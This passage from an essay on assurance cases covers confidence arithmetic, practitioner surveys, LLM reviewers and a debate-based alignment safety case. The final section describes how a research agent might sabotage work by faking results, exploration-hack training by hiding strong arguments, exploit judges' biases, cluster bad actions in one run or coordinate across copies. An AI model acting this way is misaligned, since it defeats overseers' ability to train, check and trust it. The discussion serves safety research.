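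Software can find some defeaters without a human critic. In *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*, Murugesan, Wong and colleagues (2024) record each claim as an object, a property and an environment, and translate the whole case into a logic program. Their introductory example is a father deciding whether a student, Tim, is a safe driver. One subclaim is that Tim has had no accidents, but a testimonial in the evidence mentions a minor one. Tim's licence may also be from a different state than the one he will drive in. A program can detect mismatches like these once someone has recorded the objects and environments. The case also omits the condition of Tim's car, but noticing this takes some knowledge of driving.

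### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

A single probability doesn't show whether evidence is balanced or missing. The operator might say 50% because the records contain as many bad years as good ones, or because there are no records. Dempster–Shafer theory separates the two cases by dividing confidence into belief that a claim is true, belief that it is false, and uncertainty, which supports neither. Subjective logic uses the same three quantities, which add up to 1, and connects them to ordinary probability distributions.

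Subjective logic can calculate the three from counts. With *r* observations for a claim and *s* against it,

belief = *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief = *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2), uncertainty = 2/(*r* + *s* + 2).

The 2 is a conventional weight that determines how fast uncertainty shrinks as evidence comes in. To get one probability, one usually adds half the uncertainty to the belief. For the claim that a given year's inflows stay within *Q*, this would give the following results.

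| Records | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 years within *Q* | 0.83 | 0 | 0.17 | 92% |
| 100 years within *Q* | 0.98 | 0 | 0.02 | 99% |
| 50 years within *Q*, 50 outside | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 50% |

Earlier methods applied this logic to parts of an argument. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) provides rules for a whole tree. It assigns values for belief, disbelief and uncertainty to every claim, assumption and piece of evidence. One rule combines subclaims that must all hold, another combines alternatives where one is enough, and a third, called fusion, combines several sources of evidence for the same claim.

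The author also assigns figures to each link, stating how strongly the conclusion would follow if the premise were true, and what to believe if it were false. In their worked example, Herd and colleagues gave every link a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05. Even with complete belief in all three pieces of evidence, belief in the top claim was only 0.86, with 0.14 uncertainty. With more realistic evidence, belief fell to 0.74, with 0.05 disbelief and 0.21 uncertainty.

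In a mixed tree, proofs help most at the steps that join claims. If beliefs simply multiplied, a chain of ten steps, each with a belief of 0.95, would leave a belief of only about 0.60 in the conclusion. A joining step that Lean has checked can have a belief of almost 1, so even a deep tree of proved steps adds almost no uncertainty beyond what is already in the premises.

The rules also keep assumptions visible. An author can leave a claim conditional, as in "the water stays down if the sensor is accurate", and pass the condition up the tree with it. Or the author can combine confidence in the claim with confidence in the assumption. The assumption then counts as used, and nobody should subtract the doubt about it again higher up.

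Dependence is a problem here as well. Suppose three analysts each study the same ten years of river records. Fusion for independent sources adds up their observations as if they covered 30 years, which raises belief from 0.83 to 0.94, while fusion for dependent sources averages them and leaves belief at 0.83. The author has to know which form to use. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that sources in real cases are often not independent, for example when several measurements rely on the same dataset or AI model, and they leave a systematic treatment to future work.

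### Objections to confidence numbers

Graydon and Holloway are the best-known critics of such methods. They tried to reproduce the worked examples in published papers, and either had little success or got implausible results. They also found that the inventors of these methods usually illustrated them with examples instead of testing them in experiments or against historical records. They concluded that the methods "require further validation" before anyone uses them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service.

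Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their rules are conservative and that they apply probabilities only after establishing that a case is sound, so a good number can't hide a bad argument. But they concede that the absolute values mean little, and recommend using the numbers to compare versions of an argument or to find the step where more work would help most. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) presents a newer method that calculates confidence differently depending on how independent and diverse the subclaims are. This addresses one source of implausible results, but it isn't the kind of test against experience that Graydon and Holloway asked for.

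In the reservoir case, the concession changes little. Nobody should tell the town that the argument is 96.49% certain, but the doubt about the model is 200 times the doubt about the proofs, so the advice to work on the model would still hold if both estimates were far off. It is much less certain that the model is more doubtful than the formal statement, because those estimates are 2% and 1%.

Practitioners are even more sceptical of quantitative methods than the critics. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on real cases in industries such as cars, aviation and defence. Only two had used a quantitative method on a real system. Thirteen viewed such methods negatively, and one viewed them positively because they had found that experts could give useful estimates when they had a starting figure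 to react to.

Interviewees objected to mathematics they didn't trust or couldn't explain to a regulator. They also had practical objections. One family of Dempster–Shafer methods needs four numbers for each claim at the bottom of the tree and three for each claim above. A large industrial case may have 500 claims and other elements, so someone would have to choose at least 1,500 numbers. Several people asked what a result such as 0.82 would mean, and whether 0.87 would be enough to go ahead. The most serious objection was that an unfounded number is worse than none, because managers who see it may stop asking questions.

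All 19 interviewees relied on review by other people. Twelve had used defeaters, and nine had used checklists. One participant's organisation began looking for defeaters after writing safety cases for several releases of its product, and found about 25 problems it had missed, around 12 of them hard to fix. This is only one anecdote, but it's more impressive than anything the interviewees reported about numbers. Their main complaint about defeaters was that nobody knows when to stop looking for them. A few also worried about review itself, and one thought engineers trusted it too much. Only five described checking whether the premises of each inference support its conclusion, which is the part of an untrusted AI's argument most likely to need attention.

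The participants came from the researchers' own professional networks, so the counts may not represent the whole field.

### Reviews by language models

An assurance case can run to hundreds of pages, so it would be useful if AI systems could do some of the reviewing. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash on four published cases: two for car software, one for a pump that gives patients painkillers, and one for a messaging server. The models wrote 960 reviews, each with a score from 1 (entirely correct) to 5 (entirely wrong).

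The models gave similar average scores, mostly around 3, but did not agree on individual cases. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. Such low agreement does not show that the models have the kind of independence the product rule needs, because reviewers who choose scores at random are independent too.

The written comments were better than the scores, at least when the instructions split the review into steps. DeepSeek-R1 pointed out that the case for the pump included no evidence for its claim that overdoses had been dealt with. All four models sometimes reported problems that did not exist, for example by citing nonexistent parts of a case. Yu and colleagues concluded that human reviewers are still necessary.

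Current models are much stronger, so these results probably understate what AI can now do. One researcher rated all the reviews for how informative, coherent and useful they were, without a list of known flaws to compare them with, so the study didn't measure what share of real defects a model would miss. Researchers could estimate that share by planting defects in a sound case.

### A safety case built on debate

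*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, combines theorems with steps that rest on judgement or measurement. The sketch concerns an AI company that uses an AI agent, slightly better than humans, to do AI research. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection and sends back a paper, and then the company resets the data centre. The danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by faking results.

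The company trains the agent through debate so that honesty is its best strategy, and keeps training it while it is in use. The case for safety has four main claims, two of which have subclaims.

| Claim | Proposed support | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Efficient debaters exist that play the game almost perfectly | A proof | Theorem |
| 1b. Training has settled on a stable way of playing | Rewards have stopped rising and the answers look reasonable | Empirical |
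| 1c. That way of playing is close to the best one | Evidence that the agent has not avoided better strategies | Missing |
| 2a. Debaters who play that well give nearly the same answers as an exhaustive debate | A proof | Theorem |
| 2b. An exhaustive debate gives mostly true answers | Theoretical arguments, trial debates and tests of the simulated judges | Mostly empirical, with a gap |
| 3. The agent does not become less honest in use | Continued training, correctly set up | Empirical |
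| 4. The few remaining errors cannot cause a disaster | Analysis of possible attacks, and a calculation | Judgement and arithmetic |

Nobody could run the exhaustive debate in claim 2 in practice, because it would explore every argument and counterargument and ask human judges, or a simulation of them, about each one. According to the theorem, a short debate between good players gives almost the same result. The theorem can't guarantee that this result is true, because that depends on the judges.

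The argument depends most on claim 1c. An agent could deliberately avoid trying certain strategies in training so that the training never reinforces them, which researchers call exploration hacking. For example, a debater might hide a strong counterargument from people by never using it. The debate would then appear to have settled while both sides were playing badly, and the theorem about good players would not apply. Buhl and colleagues list several ideas for ruling this out, such as holding one debater fixed and training its opponent further to see whether the first debater's rewards fall. They say they do not yet know how to get a robust guarantee. They also call their view that this is the main way for claim 1c to fail "mostly a hunch", and they leave the box for its evidence blank.

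Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that claim 1c is false can be at most 80% confident that the whole argument is sound, however rigorous the theorems are. Newer debate protocols help with claim 2a, but no protocol can show that a particular agent tried its best in training.

The second large assumption is that the judges' errors are not systematic. Random errors tend to cancel out over many training examples, but the agent will learn to exploit a bias that all the judges share. Buhl and colleagues expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case. Trial debates on questions with known answers can measure judges' accuracy, but accuracy varied a great deal in the experiments on debate judges, and success on mathematics may not carry over to research plans. A simulated judge is also an AI and might misrepresent what people would say.

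Claim 2b also requires the arguments to be stable. The sketch gives no evidence for this and leaves that box blank too. This gap is less dangerous than the others because the protocol is meant to give no answer when an argument is unstable.

Another objection to claim 2b is that an agent could give a word one meaning in one subclaim and another elsewhere. Judges who each see only one subclaim would not notice, and the debate protocol in the sketch does not check for it. Lean would prevent this only in the formal parts of an argument.

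Claim 4 depends on the setting being "low-stakes", so that no small number of errors can do much harm. Let ρ be the most harm that one decision can do, *k* the number of decisions before the agent is trained again, and ε′ the error rate that remains after training. Over *T* decisions, the total harm is then on the order of

ρ*k*√*T* + ρε′*T*.

The first term accounts for correcting the agent as conditions change, and it shrinks per decision over time. The second term never shrinks per decision, so an error rate that is tolerable over a month of work may not be tolerable over years.

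The calculation for a single run also depends on how errors are spread across runs. Suppose that an agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, that 0.1% of its actions are bad on average, and that sabotage requires ten bad actions. If errors were independent, ten or more would occur in about one run in ten million. But a dishonest agent could choose to behave perfectly in nine runs and take ten bad actions in the tenth, and its average would still be 0.1%. An average error rate therefore guarantees only that sabotage happens in no more than one run in ten. For a stronger guarantee, the company has to limit how far errors can cluster within a run. Buhl and colleagues address the related danger of coordination between runs by resetting the data centre each time, though they note that copies of one system might coordinate without communicating.

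They also propose that, as a final check on each paper, the company hold several debates about whether it contains false claims and use the paper only if it passes every one. This helps against random mistakes. But if the debates have the same debaters and judges, a falsehood that the judges cannot recognise will pass all of them, just as the three hydrologists approved the same flawed model.

Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong case like this, and they wrote the sketch partly to find out what research is missing. They also say it doesn't extend to high-stakes uses, where a single bad action could be catastrophic. In those uses, claim 4 is false by definition, and claim 3 fails because retraining would come too late. One of their suggestions is to have the agent propose many candidate actions, and to debate and retrain on those before it carries any out. They think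 this might repair claim 3, but would repair claim 4 only in part.
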